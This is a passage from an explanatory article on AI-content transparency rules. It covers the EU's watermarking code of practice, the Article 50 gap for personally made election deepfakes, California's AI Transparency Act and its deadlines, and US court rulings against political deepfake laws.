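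A voluntary code sets out how companies can meet the requirements. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the drafters found no single marking technique good enough, and that signatories must use at least two layers where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata. They must also give outsiders a way to check whether content came from AI.

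The Act has a large gap for elections. The Commission's guidance excludes people who use AI in a personal capacity, and gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media. A political consultant such as Kramer would probably count as a professional and have to disclose the fake, but a party's unpaid supporter would not. The supporter's fake should still contain a hidden mark if it came from a tool that complies with the Act, but Article 50 does not require social networks to preserve that mark or show it to anyone.

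California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to filling this second gap. Providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users must put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio those systems make, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. The amendment also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find in content, and bars them from knowingly stripping it out, from 1 January 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers choose to record such data.

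None of this was fully in place for the midterms of November 2026, when most of the AI-made campaign videos that researchers found carried no disclosure. American states have also tried to restrict political deepfakes directly, but by September 2026 federal judges had struck down such laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). The Transparency Act should be easier to defend because it regulates hidden data and detection tools rather than what a campaign may say about its opponent, though a company could still argue that the state is forcing it to speak.
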